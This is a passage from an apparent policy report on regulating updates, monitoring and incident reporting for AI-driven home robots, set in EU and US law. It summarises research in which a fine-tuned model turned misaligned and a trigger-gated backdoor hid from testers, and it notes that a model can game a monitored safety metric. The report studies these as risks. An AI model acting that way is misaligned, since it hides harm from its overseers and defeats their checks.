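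Testing this way is fast because it skips the hours when the robot is folding towels in an empty room. But it doesn't show how the robot would behave in scenes that nobody thought to include. To estimate the injury rate in homes, the company would also need to know how often each scene occurs there, which it would probably have to learn from robots already in use.

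## Updates that change how a sold robot behaves

A company's test results apply only to the version of the robot's movement model that it tested, and the example fleet gets a new version every month. The company has to decide how much testing to repeat each time. In some other industries a regulator would check that decision, but home robot companies mostly decide on their own.

### Why new weights are not a patch

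An engineer who fixes a bug in ordinary software changes a few lines, and she can usually list the functions that depend on them and retest only those. Retraining a movement model can change all of its weights at once, and the robot uses the same weights to carry tea, open doors and fold towels, so nobody can list the tasks that the new version leaves unchanged. Some companies save money by training only a small add-on to the weights, but the add-on is usually active during every task, so it can also affect any of them.

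The best-known demonstration that retraining a model on one task can change its behavior on others involved a chatbot. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which programming requests were answered with insecure code and no mention of the flaws. The retrained model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. On eight questions the researchers selected, about 20% of its answers were harmful, compared with none from the original model. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training data asked for insecure code for a security class, even though the code was the same.

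Another of their experiments is more worrying for anyone who tests updates. The researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request. Its answers to other requests also became harmful, but only when the trigger was present, so testers who didn't know about the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

Robot companies are unlikely to train their models on sabotage, but ordinary training can cause problems too. Chang and colleagues made the robot model π0.5 more harmful by training it on harmless demonstrations. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI said the version had done well in automated tests and user trials, although some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI thought a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up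 ratings had weakened the reward that limited flattery. The company in the fleet example made a similar mistake when it rewarded quick deliveries.

A company can look for lost skills by repeating its old tests. Suppose the robot does 200 chores and the company runs each one 100 times with every new version. At five minutes a run, 50 test robots would finish in about a day and a half. That would reveal a chore the robot now mostly fails, but 100 runs without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 3%. Rare injuries could become ten times as common without showing up in such a test. The company would have to test dangerous scenes separately, and then release the update to a few homes before the rest.

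### When EU law treats an updated robot as new

In EU law, a substantial modification is a change after sale that is large enough to require the product to be assessed again as if new. Three laws define the term, and whether the update that taught the example fleet to reach past people's shoulders qualifies depends on the law.

| Law | When a change is substantial | The example update |
|---|---|---|
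| General Product Safety Regulation, Article 13 | It affects safety in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee, and it changes a hazard, creates one or raises the risk | Probably meets these criteria, but the article concerns changes by someone other than the maker |
| Machinery Regulation, Article 3 | The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, and it adds a hazard or risk that requires new guards or protective devices, or measures for stability or strength | Not substantial |
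| AI Act, Article 3 | The initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan it, and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose | Probably substantial, if the robot is high-risk |

Article 13 of the General Product Safety Regulation mainly determines who counts as the manufacturer. If a start-up sold new model weights that changed how another company's robot moves and made it more dangerous, the start-up would take on a manufacturer's duties. The article adds little when the original maker updates its own robots, because that maker already has those duties.

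Article 13 of the European Union's General Product Safety Regulation probably doesn't apply directly to a robot with Wi-Fi. Article 2 exempts products with their own harmonised safety rules from the section on manufacturers' duties, which includes Article 13, and the Radio Equipment Directive sets such rules for these robots. The Directive requires the maker to update the robot's technical documentation continuously, but it doesn't define a substantial modification. The European Commission's *Blue Guide* (2022), a general handbook on product rules, gives criteria close to those of Article 13. It treats a software update as maintenance unless the update could affect the product's compliance.

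By that standard, the example update was more than maintenance because it raised the risk of scalds. The company should have reassessed the robot before releasing the update. But the radio rules let a maker assess physical safety itself, so the same engineers who missed the shortcut would have done the new assessment.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation covers digital changes as well as physical ones, but only if they were "not foreseen or planned by the manufacturer". Read literally, that wording excludes every update a maker sends on purpose. A stricter reading excludes only changes the maker had already planned when it first sold the machine. The Regulation's definition of a machine's lifetime somewhat supports this reading, because it includes later digital modifications "foreseen by the manufacturer".

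Even on the stricter reading, the example update would not be substantial. An update is substantial only if the added risk requires either a guard or protective device that involves changing the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. The shortcut requires neither, because the remedy is a better set of weights. An update that made the robot walk fast enough to topple might qualify.

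The AI Act has the most useful rule for planning updates. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the provider made the change itself. For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation at the first assessment. The provider of such a robot could specify, for example, that later versions may deliver drinks faster but must keep hot ones at least half a metre from a seated person. An update within those limits would need no new assessment, but one that let the robot bring hot drinks closer would fall outside the exemption.

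A plan such as "We will improve the model every month" is too vague for anyone to assess the safety of an update. The AI Act handles this better than the Machinery Regulation because it ties the plan to an assessment. But a home robot is probably neither high-risk under the AI Act nor covered by the Machinery Regulation, so the EU's clearest rules on planned changes may not apply to it.

### Who pays for a bad update in Europe

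To get compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024), an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove that the maker was careless.

Software counts as a product under the Directive even if it runs in the cloud, unless it is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The burned child's parents could therefore claim against the robot company and, if the movement model was defective, against the developer that supplied it as a component.

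Under the 1985 directive that the new Directive replaces, a maker could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. The example company would have had a strong defence, because its robots left the factory with a model that went around people's chairs. The new Directive's biggest change for updates is that it removes this defence when the defect comes from software, including an update, that is within the manufacturer's control. A maker that can still send updates has that control. Courts deciding how much safety people were entitled to expect can also consider the product's ability to learn or acquire new features after sale.

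A company can also be liable for failing to send an update. If it knows about the shortcut and leaves the old weights in place, it can't rely on the timing defence, because the Directive also removes that defence when the defect is due to a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety". The Directive doesn't create a separate duty to supply updates, and a product is not defective merely because a better version exists. The recitals indicate that a maker should not be liable if the owner doesn't install a safety update the maker has supplied. Companies will therefore have a reason to install safety updates automatically, or at least to record who declined them.

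Proof is often the hardest part of a case about a learned model, and the Directive makes it easier. If the parents present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. It also presumes this if the robot obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use or did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the parents need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

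The Directive does not clearly require a company to keep old model versions, so a company that deletes each version when the next one comes out may avoid having to disclose it. The duty to disclose covers evidence at the company's disposal, which may not include a file deleted before anyone complained. The parents could still rely on the rule about complexity, and a judge might be unsympathetic to a company that kept no copy of the software it was running in 10,000 homes.

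The company could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Member states can restrict this defence, and it would be weak here because a test with a child-sized dummy would have revealed the shortcut within minutes.

For a while, two families with identical robots may have different rights, because the Directive applies only to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Suppose the company placed one robot on the market on 1 December 2026 and the other on 15 December, and both receive the faulty update in January. The new rules clearly cover only the second robot. The first family could argue that the update is itself a product, since software now counts as one, and that the company placed it on the market in January. This seems reasonable, but no court has ruled on it yet.

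### No review before an update in the United States

A company needs no approval to sell a home robot in the United States or to update it later. Companies must certify that a product meets any mandatory standard that applies, but no such standard covers how a household robot moves. If a material change to a children's product could affect compliance, the company must have a laboratory test the product again. That could matter for a toy robot, although the rule seems to concern the units a factory makes after the change.

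In 2021 CPSC staff suggested asking whether each new version of a learning product is still safe, but the suggestion isn't binding. The example company could legally send its faulty update to every American customer overnight without telling the agency. The CPSC can act once the update has created a hazard.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews some updates to medical devices in advance. In 2022 Congress let it approve a predetermined change control plan, a list of changes that the maker can later introduce without a new application. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, a plan for a device with AI has three parts. The maker first describes the changes it intends to make. It then sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release the new version, including what that version must achieve to pass. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks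 of the changes, including how the changes could affect one another. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

For the example fleet, the plan might have permitted faster deliveries. Whether it would have prevented the burn depends on the tests. The faulty version would have passed if the tests had measured only speed, dropped cups and hard collisions. It would have failed if the agency's reviewers had insisted on testing deliveries past a seated dummy, and the company could not then have released it under the plan. The plan's advantage is that someone outside the company reads the list of tests and can ask what is missing.

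The FDA prefers an update plan to cover a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify. That suits software that looks for tumours in scans, because it has one job and a known way to score it. A movement model has hundreds of jobs, and its maker often can't predict which of them an update will change. A plan for a home robot would work better if it listed the behaviour that must stay the same, such as how far the robot keeps hot drinks from people. The larger obstacle is that the CPSC, unlike the FDA, doesn't approve products before sale, so Congress would have to give it a new power to approve such plans.

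Cars have a different system. UN Regulation 156, which the EU, Japan and other countries apply, requires a carmaker to have procedures for managing software updates. An authority audits these procedures and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The carmaker must keep a record of the software on its vehicles. Before each update, it must check whether the change affects anything the authority approved when it first allowed that type of car on the road, and go back to the authority if it does. It must also protect updates against tampering, tell owners what each update changes, and make sure the car can return to an earlier version or a safe state if installation fails.

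If these rules had applied to the fleet, investigators would have known which version each robot was running when the child was burned, but the rules might not have stopped the update. If the original approval covered the robot's braking and balance but not where it carries hot drinks, the company could honestly have recorded that the update affected nothing approved. The rule on failed installations wouldn't have helped either, because this update installed correctly. The Regulation's effectiveness depends on the list of approved characteristics, and no such list exists for home robots.

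UL 5500, which UL first published in 2018, is the closest thing to an American standard for updating household products. It covers remote updates to software that affects a product's safety and its compliance with the standard for that type of product, and it addresses whether the update suits the hardware. This helps prevent an update from reaching the wrong model of robot or disabling a temperature cut-off. But the fleet's new weights would probably have passed, because they came from the right company, suited the hardware and left the force and speed limits unchanged. A company could also argue that UL 5500 doesn't apply to the weights, because it covers only the safety-rated control layer and not the movement model.

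### Foreign-made robots and the FCC

One US agency does restrict robot updates in advance, but for security reasons rather than to prevent injuries. On 28 July, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026) added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that the government considers an unacceptable security risk. Products on the list can't get the FCC authorisation that most electronic products need before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. The security agencies behind the decision feared that foreign governments could use robots to spy on Americans or take control of the machines. Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC adds foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices* describes some of their evidence, including a flaw that let an attacker take over certain humanoids and spread the attack to others nearby.

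The definition covers machines that can move along the ground and operate at a distance from a human operator, and that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (two kilograms) including any dock. They must also have a sensor that perceives their surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls functions such as autonomous navigation. As quoted in Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, this software includes "AI or machine-learning model weights", whether they run on the robot or elsewhere. NEO and many robot vacuum cleaners fit the definition, but robots that the FDA regulates as medical devices do not.

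The definition names model weights, but Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that only the hardware determines whether a robot counts as foreign-made. A robot is domestic if the company manufactures it in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of the total component cost, rising to 75% in 2029. An American robot with weights trained in China is therefore not on the list, but a robot built abroad is, even if its weights or its manufacturer are American.

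Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* points out that the component requirement does not apply to commercially available off-the-shelf products, an exception that Sidley does not mention. If the exception applies here, a mass-market robot assembled in California from mostly Chinese parts could count as domestic. A robot that has only just reached its first customers might not qualify, because federal purchasing rules limit the exception to products already sold in substantial quantities.

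The listing would also have stopped updates to foreign-made robots already on sale. Under an FCC rule in force since December 2025, makers of listed equipment can't use the simplified procedures for changing an authorised product. Those procedures cover Class I changes, which do not degrade the characteristics the FCC accepted and usually need no filing, and Class II changes, which require test results and the agency's acknowledgement. Without an exception, a robot authorised in June could not have received even a security patch in August. Foreign-made drones were barred from such updates for 30 days last winter, between their listing and the FCC's exception for them.

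The FCC made an exception for robots on the day of the listing. Its *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows "software and firmware updates that mitigate harm to U.S. consumers" until at least 1 January 2029 for robots that the agency authorised before 28 July 2026. The permitted updates include all those that "ensure the continued functionality of the devices", such as security patches and updates for compatibility with new operating systems.

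A safety fix should qualify. The FCC's examples concern security and compatibility, but new weights that make a robot keep hot drinks away from children also mitigate harm to consumers, as would restoring the previous month's weights.

It is much less clear that an upgrade qualifies for the FCC's software waiver. Teaching a robot to unload the dishwasher gives it a new function, but doesn't mitigate harm or preserve an existing function. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the waiver as covering "basic" updates. It also explains that a maker seeking a separate waiver for a hardware change should not use the change to improve performance or capability. The software waiver has no such condition, so a company could argue that the FCC left it out deliberately. It could also argue that these rules never restricted new weights, since new weights don't alter the radio. But the FCC evidently believes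 that its rules would block ordinary security patches, which usually don't alter the radio either. An update that only adds abilities probably falls outside the waiver.

Most updates to a learned model would be harder to classify, because a single file of weights can contain both a safety fix and the ability to do a dozen new chores. A company can't easily send them separately, and it would naturally describe the whole file as a safety update. The FCC would be unlikely to notice, since Class I changes generally need no filing. A cautious company might train a version with only the fix, but that version would need its own safety tests.

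If the example fleet were foreign-made and authorised before 28 July, the FCC's rule would probably have prohibited the faulty update in the United States, because the update made the robots faster without mitigating any harm. The prohibition would not have been based on the update's danger, and the rule would also have prohibited a safe update that made the robots better at folding towels.

Foreign makers can avoid these limits if the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, grants them a Conditional Approval. They must apply by 1 January 2028. In September, the department approved the first robots, four ranges of lawnmowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna (Davis, 2026, *FCC Grants First Robotics Ban Exemption to a Robomower Company*). Approval takes a robot off the list, so its maker can use the FCC's ordinary procedures for updates.

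Nobody knows what will happen to other foreign-made robots after the waiver's earliest end date. Squire Patton Boggs notes that the FCC has linked the longer-term position to a rulemaking that had not begun when the firm wrote. The FCC (2026) assured consumers in its fact sheet that the listing does not affect robots they already own, but for safety updates this is true only while the waiver lasts. If the waiver ended in January 2029 without a replacement, a family could keep using a robot bought in 2026, but its maker could no longer legally send an update to fix dangerous behavior.

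## Monitoring robots in homes after sale

Most updates reach homes without outside review, so the first evidence that one has gone wrong usually comes from the robots in use and the people who live with them. When a maker systematically collects and studies this evidence, regulators call it post-market monitoring. In the example fleet, the maker would use it to find out that the robots have started reaching past people's shoulders, ideally before one burns a child.

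### Who sees what, and when

The company would see most of the evidence long before anyone else.

| Signal | Who sees it first | How soon | What it would contain about the child's burn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact and force logs | The company, if the robots upload them | Minutes to a day | A faint touch |
| Triggers of the safety-rated control layer | The company | Minutes to a day | Nothing |
| Teleoperator interventions | The company | At once | Nothing, because no operator was connected |
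| Owner complaints | The company | Hours to weeks | The parents' account, if they complain |
| Hospital injury data | The hospital, then the CPSC | A day or so for the CPSC, 4 to 16 months for the public | A short note, if the hospital is in the sample |
| Public complaint database | The CPSC, then the company, then everyone | About three weeks | The parents' account, if they file a report |

Force logs arrive quickly but are hard to interpret, because the robot touches objects constantly in normal use. If each robot makes 300 contacts a day with doors, cups and towels, the fleet logs three million a day, and the touch on the child's arm looks much like a touch on a cushion. Triggers of the safety-rated control layer are easier to interpret, because each one means that the robot approached or passed a fixed limit. If an update doubles the number of triggers per robot-hour, the company should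 stop the release even if nobody has been hurt.

Teleoperators can notice things that no sensor measures, such as a frightened toddler. But an operator may take over because the robot is about to hit someone or because it is folding a shirt badly, so the company has to record the reason each time. It also has to count teleoperated hours separately, because if operators do all the difficult chores, the model's own safety record will look better than it should.

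Owners' complaints can report injuries that the robot's logs don't record. These complaints usually go to customer service, where an employee might file a spilled drink as a cleaning problem. Unless someone links each complaint to the model version the robot was running, 20 families could report the same fault to different employees without anyone noticing the pattern.

### Hospital data and its rebuilding

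The CPSC's main source of injury data is the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), which estimates national injury numbers from a sample of emergency departments. Griffin (2026), in *Modernization or Misstep*, explains how a case enters the system. Hospital staff describe the injury in the patient's record. A coordinator reads that day's records, picks out injuries involving consumer products, gives each product a code, and adds a short description. The CPSC collects the results every night. A full year's data usually becomes public the following April, according to CPSC's *National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS)*.

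The NEISS sample is too small to detect injuries from a fleet of 10,000 robots. The CPSC (2026) says that roughly 70 of more than 5,000 emergency departments take part, and that 14 states have none. If a fleet scalded two children a year, and they were equally likely to go to any department, one of these scalds would appear in NEISS about every 36 years. The wait may be shorter if the sample favours large hospitals, but it would still be far too long.

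The product codes are also a problem. CPSC's *NEISS Product Code Comparability Table* (2023) lists types of product, such as vacuum cleaners (code 0115), but not the maker, model or software version. New products can wait years for a code. Hoverboards, a popular Christmas present in 2015, didn't get one until January 2020. Until a product has a code, analysts have to search the descriptions, which are limited to 400 characters and may not include the word "robot".

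A code for a type of toy doesn't show whether the toy contained AI. This makes it hard to be reassured by Feldman's statement, in his February speech to toy makers, that the agency's injury surveillance and incident data had produced no evidence that AI in toys had injured children.

In July the CPSC announced a rebuilt system, NEISS-R, which it expects to be fully in effect by early 2027. A contractor, Konza Health, will extract electronic health records automatically, filter them and send the relevant ones to the agency. Burr & Forman's *CPSC's NEISS Overhaul* gives a target of 100 hospitals across all 50 states and an expected volume of about two million records a year, up from 400,000. CPSC staff plan to use AI to summarise injury data and detect new hazards earlier.

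Software that reads free text would be an improvement because it could find "burned by robot carrying tea" without a product code. But 100 hospitals are still only about 2% of the total, so an injury from the same fleet would appear in the data about once every 25 years. Automation also removes the coordinators, who judged what to report, and a former CPSC chairman has warned that data quality may suffer.

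It isn't certain that 100 hospitals will join. Seitz, Rosenfeld and Tahir (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Demands Hospitals Share Emergency Room Records* that the contractor had told hospitals they had to hand over identifiable records of emergency patients, including people whose injuries were unrelated to consumer products. Feldman has since said that participation is voluntary, according to Route Fifty's *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (2026), but neither he nor his agency would say how many hospitals had agreed. A letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) on 3 September called on the agency to suspend the project.

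The CPSC would have to contact the family to learn which robot and software version burned a child. It does this in fewer than 1% of NEISS cases. Route Fifty reports that under the new system, Konza will keep patients' contact details for up to six months for this purpose. By the end of six months, the example company would have released about six newer versions of the software.

Public complaint databases can be quicker. Anyone can report an injury, or a risk of one, on the CPSC's SaferProducts.gov. The agency normally has five business days to send the report to the manufacturer, and publishes it ten business days later with any comment from the manufacturer. Unlike a hospital record, the report must identify the manufacturer. In Europe, consumers can report a risky product through the European Commission's Safety Gate Portal, which passes the information to national authorities, or complain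 to those authorities directly. All these channels depend on families knowing about them.

### What the law requires companies to watch

The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation requires manufacturers to give consumers a public channel for reporting accidents and safety problems. Manufacturers must investigate safety complaints and keep an internal register of them. For ten years after supplying a product, they must also be able to describe the complaints and known accidents to authorities on request. However, like the Regulation's rules on substantial modification, these duties probably don't apply directly to a robot with Wi-Fi. The Radio Equipment Directive has looser rules. Makers must investigate complaints, test samples of products already on the market, and keep a register if necessary, but only where the risks make this appropriate, as they surely do for a robot that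 carries hot drinks around children.

The duty to investigate complaints starts when a customer writes in. Article 72 of the AI Act goes further by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance "actively and systematically" throughout its lifetime. The provider must follow a written post-market monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The example company would have to decide before the first sale which events to count, how to collect data on them, and how to judge whether the robot still meets the Act's requirements.

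Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology laws, lists the monitoring duties in Article 72 as in force since 2 August 2026. The duties probably have little effect on physical products before August 2028, when the rules that classify some of those products as high-risk begin to apply. Even then, Article 72 is unlikely to cover home robots, which are probably not high-risk.

US law places no general duty on manufacturers to monitor consumer products after sale. The Consumer Product Safety Act makes the government responsible for collecting injury data, which the CPSC gathers from news stories, death certificates, consumer complaints and medical records. A company has to report certain hazards once it has information about them, and it can't ignore complaints that a careful company would have investigated. But no general rule requires it to collect force logs from its robots or count how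 often they come close to people. Manufacturers are therefore mostly free to decide how closely to monitor their robots, even though they are by far the best placed to detect the danger.

### Testing an update on a tenth of the fleet

Suppose the example company does want to monitor its robots for harm. It releases each new version to 1,000 of its 10,000 robots for 30 days before sending it to the rest. The existing version causes one harmful contact (one that leaves at least a bruise) per 100,000 robot-hours, and a new version triples that rate.

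The trial produces 90,000 robot-hours, so the company should expect 0.9 harmful contacts if the update changed nothing and 2.7 if it tripled the rate. If contacts occur independently and at a constant rate, the number follows a Poisson distribution. With an expected number of μ, the probability of seeing at least three is

P(3 or more) = 1 − e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2)

This gives 6% for μ = 0.9 and 51% for μ = 2.7. An alarm set at three contacts would therefore catch the bad update about half the time. Otherwise, the company would send it to everyone after a trial that looked successful.

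An alarm set at two contacts would catch 75% of such updates but would also go off in 23% of trials of harmless ones. With an update every month, the company would get nearly three false alarms a year. Even with the alarm set at three, slightly more than half of all alarms will be false if one update in ten triples the rate and the others change nothing. An alarm doesn't prove that an update is dangerous, but the company should still pause the release and investigate, because a delay is minor compared with an injury.

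With the update on all 10,000 robots, the company would expect 9 harmful contacts in a month without the change and 27 with it. An alarm set at 15 contacts would detect the change 99.5% of the time and give a false alarm 4% of the time. But it would typically go off around day 17, after the robots had hurt about ten more people than usual. Waiting until the end of the month would raise that to 18. The trial on a tenth of the fleet often fails to detect the problem, but it would limit the harm to about two extra contacts.

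Running the trial for three months, with an alarm that triggers at six contacts, would raise the detection rate to 82%. By then, two more updates would be waiting, and a company under pressure to release new chores would be tempted to combine them. The longer trial would also delay any safety fix in the update, so urgent fixes need a faster release process.

These figures assume that the company knows its baseline and that the trial homes resemble the others. The company should choose the trial homes at random, because volunteers might mostly be enthusiasts without small children. It should also compare them with the remaining 9,000 homes over the same weeks, because contacts may rise during school holidays regardless of the software.

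### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have injured someone but did not. The company might count every time a robot's hand passes within ten centimetres of a person at more than half a metre a second when the robot isn't handing anything over. Suppose these near misses happen 30 times as often as harmful contacts, and an update triples both rates.

| Event counted | Robots and days | Expected without the change | Expected with it | Alarm at | Catches the change | Rings falsely |
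|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful contacts | 1,000 for 30 days | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 | 51% | 6% |
| Harmful contacts | 10,000 for 30 days | 9 | 27 | 15 | 99.5% | 4% |
| Near misses | 1,000 for 7 days | 6.3 | 18.9 | 12 | 96% | 3% |
| Near misses | 1,000 for 30 days | 27 | 81 | 40 | Over 99.9% | 1% |

One week of near-miss data from a tenth of the fleet is almost as informative as a month of injury data from the whole fleet, and collecting it would probably cost less than one extra injury.

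The shortcut past people's shoulders would have been even easier to spot. Suppose each of the 1,000 robots makes five deliveries a day, and one delivery in 20 is a hot drink going past somebody seated. The robots would then have 250 chances a day to take the shortcut. If the old version reached past the person 2% of the time and the new one 70%, the number of shortcuts would rise from 5 a day to 175. The company would know by the first evening if it had decided to measure the distance between hot drinks and people.

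Near misses can replace injuries as a measure of safety only if the two have the same causes. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, estimated that for each major injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Many companies concluded that reducing the small accidents would prevent the large ones. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, an independent panel found that BP had mistaken its improving rate of personal injuries for evidence that its refineries were safe from such disasters. Preventing slips and falls does little to prevent an explosion. Similarly, a robot that brushes past adults less often may be just as likely to leave a stove on.

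For near misses to track injuries, the ratio between them also has to stay roughly constant from one version to the next. An update that makes the robot slow down near people might halve the injuries without changing the number of close passes. An update that keeps the robot further from adults but not from toddlers could reduce near misses without making the worst injuries less common. When an injury happens, the company should check whether near misses of the same kind came before it. If they usually didn't, the company is counting events that don't predict injuries.

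A robot can log how close its hand came to a person only if it detects them. If it fails to recognise a child under a blanket, it can't log its near misses with her, so there is no warning in the log before the same mistake causes an injury. A separate distance sensor would help because it doesn't depend on the model recognising a child.

Finally, the company shouldn't train the model to reduce the same number it uses to monitor safety. A model that loses points for passing within ten centimetres of a person may learn to pass at eleven. The near misses would disappear from the count while the danger stayed almost the same. A separate safety team could track some measures that the engineers never use in training.

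### Harm that the counts miss

Near misses are least useful for detecting changes in the rate of rare, severe injuries. If the fleet causes one life-threatening injury per ten million robot-hours and an update triples that rate, the expected number in a month of 900,000 robot-hours rises from 0.09 to 0.27. Either way, the month will most likely pass without such an injury. As with testing before sale, no version runs for long enough to rule out such a rate. Each severe injury therefore deserves a full investigation, even if no other has occurred.

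The company doesn't hear about all the harm its robots cause. Suppose it relies on complaints, and families report one in five harmful contacts. Even with the bad update on every robot for a month, it would expect 5.4 complaints instead of 1.8, and an alarm set at five complaints would catch the change only 63% of the time. The people least likely to complain may also be among the most vulnerable, such as a man with dementia who can't explain his bruise, or a cleaner who doesn't know who made the robot. Reporting rates can also change, so complaints may double after a news story about a burned child even though the robots behave as before.

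The hardest failures to find are those that look normal in the logs. When the robot burned the child, the log would have recorded a completed delivery, a speed within limits and a brief, light touch. Leaving a stove on or bringing the wrong pills can also look like a success. Software that searches the recordings for unusual behaviour would have missed the shortcut, because every robot took it after the update. Comparing each version's behaviour with the previous version's would work better. The company could also have people review a random sample of deliveries, including those that seemed to go well, but this means sending video from people's homes to strangers.

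### Recording in a private home

Gong and colleagues note that robots driven by foundation models can reveal people's homes, identities and habits, and that researchers have studied these privacy risks less than security. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that images from test versions of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, including one of a woman on the toilet, had ended up on social media after contractors received them for labelling. The people in those homes had agreed to the data collection, but presumably not to having the images posted online.

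The EU's General Data Protection Regulation largely doesn't cover a family's use of its robot, but it applies to the company once the company receives recordings of identifiable people. The company then needs a legal basis, may collect only what its purpose requires, and has to consider guests and children who never agreed to be recorded. Separate EU rules generally require consent before a company reads data stored on a customer's connected device, unless reading it is strictly necessary for a service the customer asked for. In the United States, about a dozen states require everyone's consent to record a private conversation.

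Consent rules can make problems harder to detect. If only 60% of the homes in the trial allow safety data to leave the robot, the chance of catching the tripled rate with an alarm at three falls from 51% to 22%. Families with small children may refuse more often than others, which would leave the company with less data from the homes where a burn would do the most harm.

Most counting doesn't need video, however. The robot can calculate on board how close its hand came to a person, then upload only that distance, the speed, the force and the model version. A company could collect data on near misses from every consenting home this way without receiving any pictures.

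### Reconstructing one event

Counts can show that something has changed, but explaining how one child got burned takes a much fuller record.

| What to keep | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The version of every model and of the safety settings, with a copy of the weights | Running the same software again |
| Camera images, joint positions and forces, with matching times | Establishing where people were and what the model received |
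| The owner's words, the planner's steps and the movement commands | Finding the step that went wrong |
| Every limit that the safety-rated control layer applied | Checking whether it changed a command |
| Whether a person was in control, and the video delay | Separating the model's mistakes from the operator's |
| Any random numbers the model started from | Reproducing the same movement |

The robot could store this record itself and overwrite the oldest part when space runs out. Two cameras at four megabits a second each produce about 11 gigabytes in three hours, so at three hours of activity a day, a 500-gigabyte drive would hold more than six weeks. Privacy is therefore a tighter limit than storage. A common compromise is to save only the minute around a trigger, as a car's event data recorder saves the seconds before a crash. That would have missed this incident, because the touch was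 too gentle to trigger anything. The family also needs a way to save the recording themselves, such as a button or a spoken command, and the robot needs to keep enough history that parents can still do this after returning from hospital.

Some privacy settings can destroy evidence. If the robot blurs people before it stores an image, investigators may not be able to tell, for example, whether a child was reaching for a cup. The robot could instead encrypt and store the original image, which the company could view only with the family's agreement or under a court order.

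Where the European Union's rules on complaint registers apply, the company may keep personal data only as long as necessary for the investigation, and never for more than five years. But the weights of a small movement model probably reveal little about any household, and 12 versions a year at 320 megabytes each take up less than four gigabytes, so neither privacy nor storage cost is a good reason to delete the version the robot was running when it burned the child.

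## Mandatory reporting of hazards and injuries

In the example fleet, the company holds the complaints, the movement logs and the faulty weights. Regulators see little of this unless the company shares it, so the law requires companies to report certain hazards and injuries. The CPSC depends heavily on these reports. According to a legal guide on Mondaq, the agency's budget request for fiscal 2026 covered 459 full-time staff to oversee thousands of types of product, down from about 545 staff two years earlier.

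### What an American company has to report

Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to report information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product breaks a mandatory safety rule, or a voluntary standard that the CPSC has formally relied on instead of writing a rule. No such rule or standard covers how a home robot moves, so its maker's duty to report depends on whether the information indicates a defect that could create a substantial product hazard (the test for ordering corrective action), or an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

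The word "could" makes the duty to report much wider than the power to order a recall. A company has to report even if its product has not hurt anyone, and CPSC staff advise "when in doubt, report". CPSC says that many reports lead to no corrective action, and a company can deny in its report that the product is defective.

In its reporting rule, the Consumer Product Safety Commission presumes that an injury is serious if, for example, it keeps someone away from school or work for more than a day. A company must report "grievous" injuries, such as severe burns, if a defect may have caused them, unless it has investigated and concluded that the information isn't reportable.

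Under the rule, companies should study engineering data, complaints, injury claims, safety-related design changes, information from other firms and relevant events abroad. A burn in Germany can therefore require a report in the United States. New model weights that make a robot keep hot drinks further from people are surely a safety-related design change. Section 15(b) has no exception for a hazard that the company has already fixed, so sending the new weights overnight does not remove the duty to report. The company can skip the report only if it actually knows that the CPSC already has adequate information.

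### When the clock starts

A company must report within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information. If it is truly unsure whether information is reportable, it can investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. The agency's timing rule, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 1115.14*, allows up to five days for information to reach the chief executive or whoever is responsible for reporting. Weekends and holidays don't count.

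A company that used every allowance would take 16 working days, a little over three weeks, to report. That is quick for a treadmill that stays the same for years. But the example company replaces its movement model every month, so it could file its report just before it releases the next version.

A company can't delay its reporting deadline by ignoring complaints, because the CPSC treats it as knowing what it would have learned by investigating them with due care. The CPSC also treats the company as knowing any information received by an employee who could be expected to understand its significance. An engineer who compares two versions of the model clearly qualifies, but a customer service worker may not.

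The law is less clear about logs that only software has processed. If a monitoring program flags a rise in close passes and nobody opens the alert, no employee has received the information. The CPSC could still argue that a reasonable robot company would have opened the alert, and it would probably win, because the rule holds companies to what a "reasonable and prudent manufacturer" would know.

### Who gets to read the report

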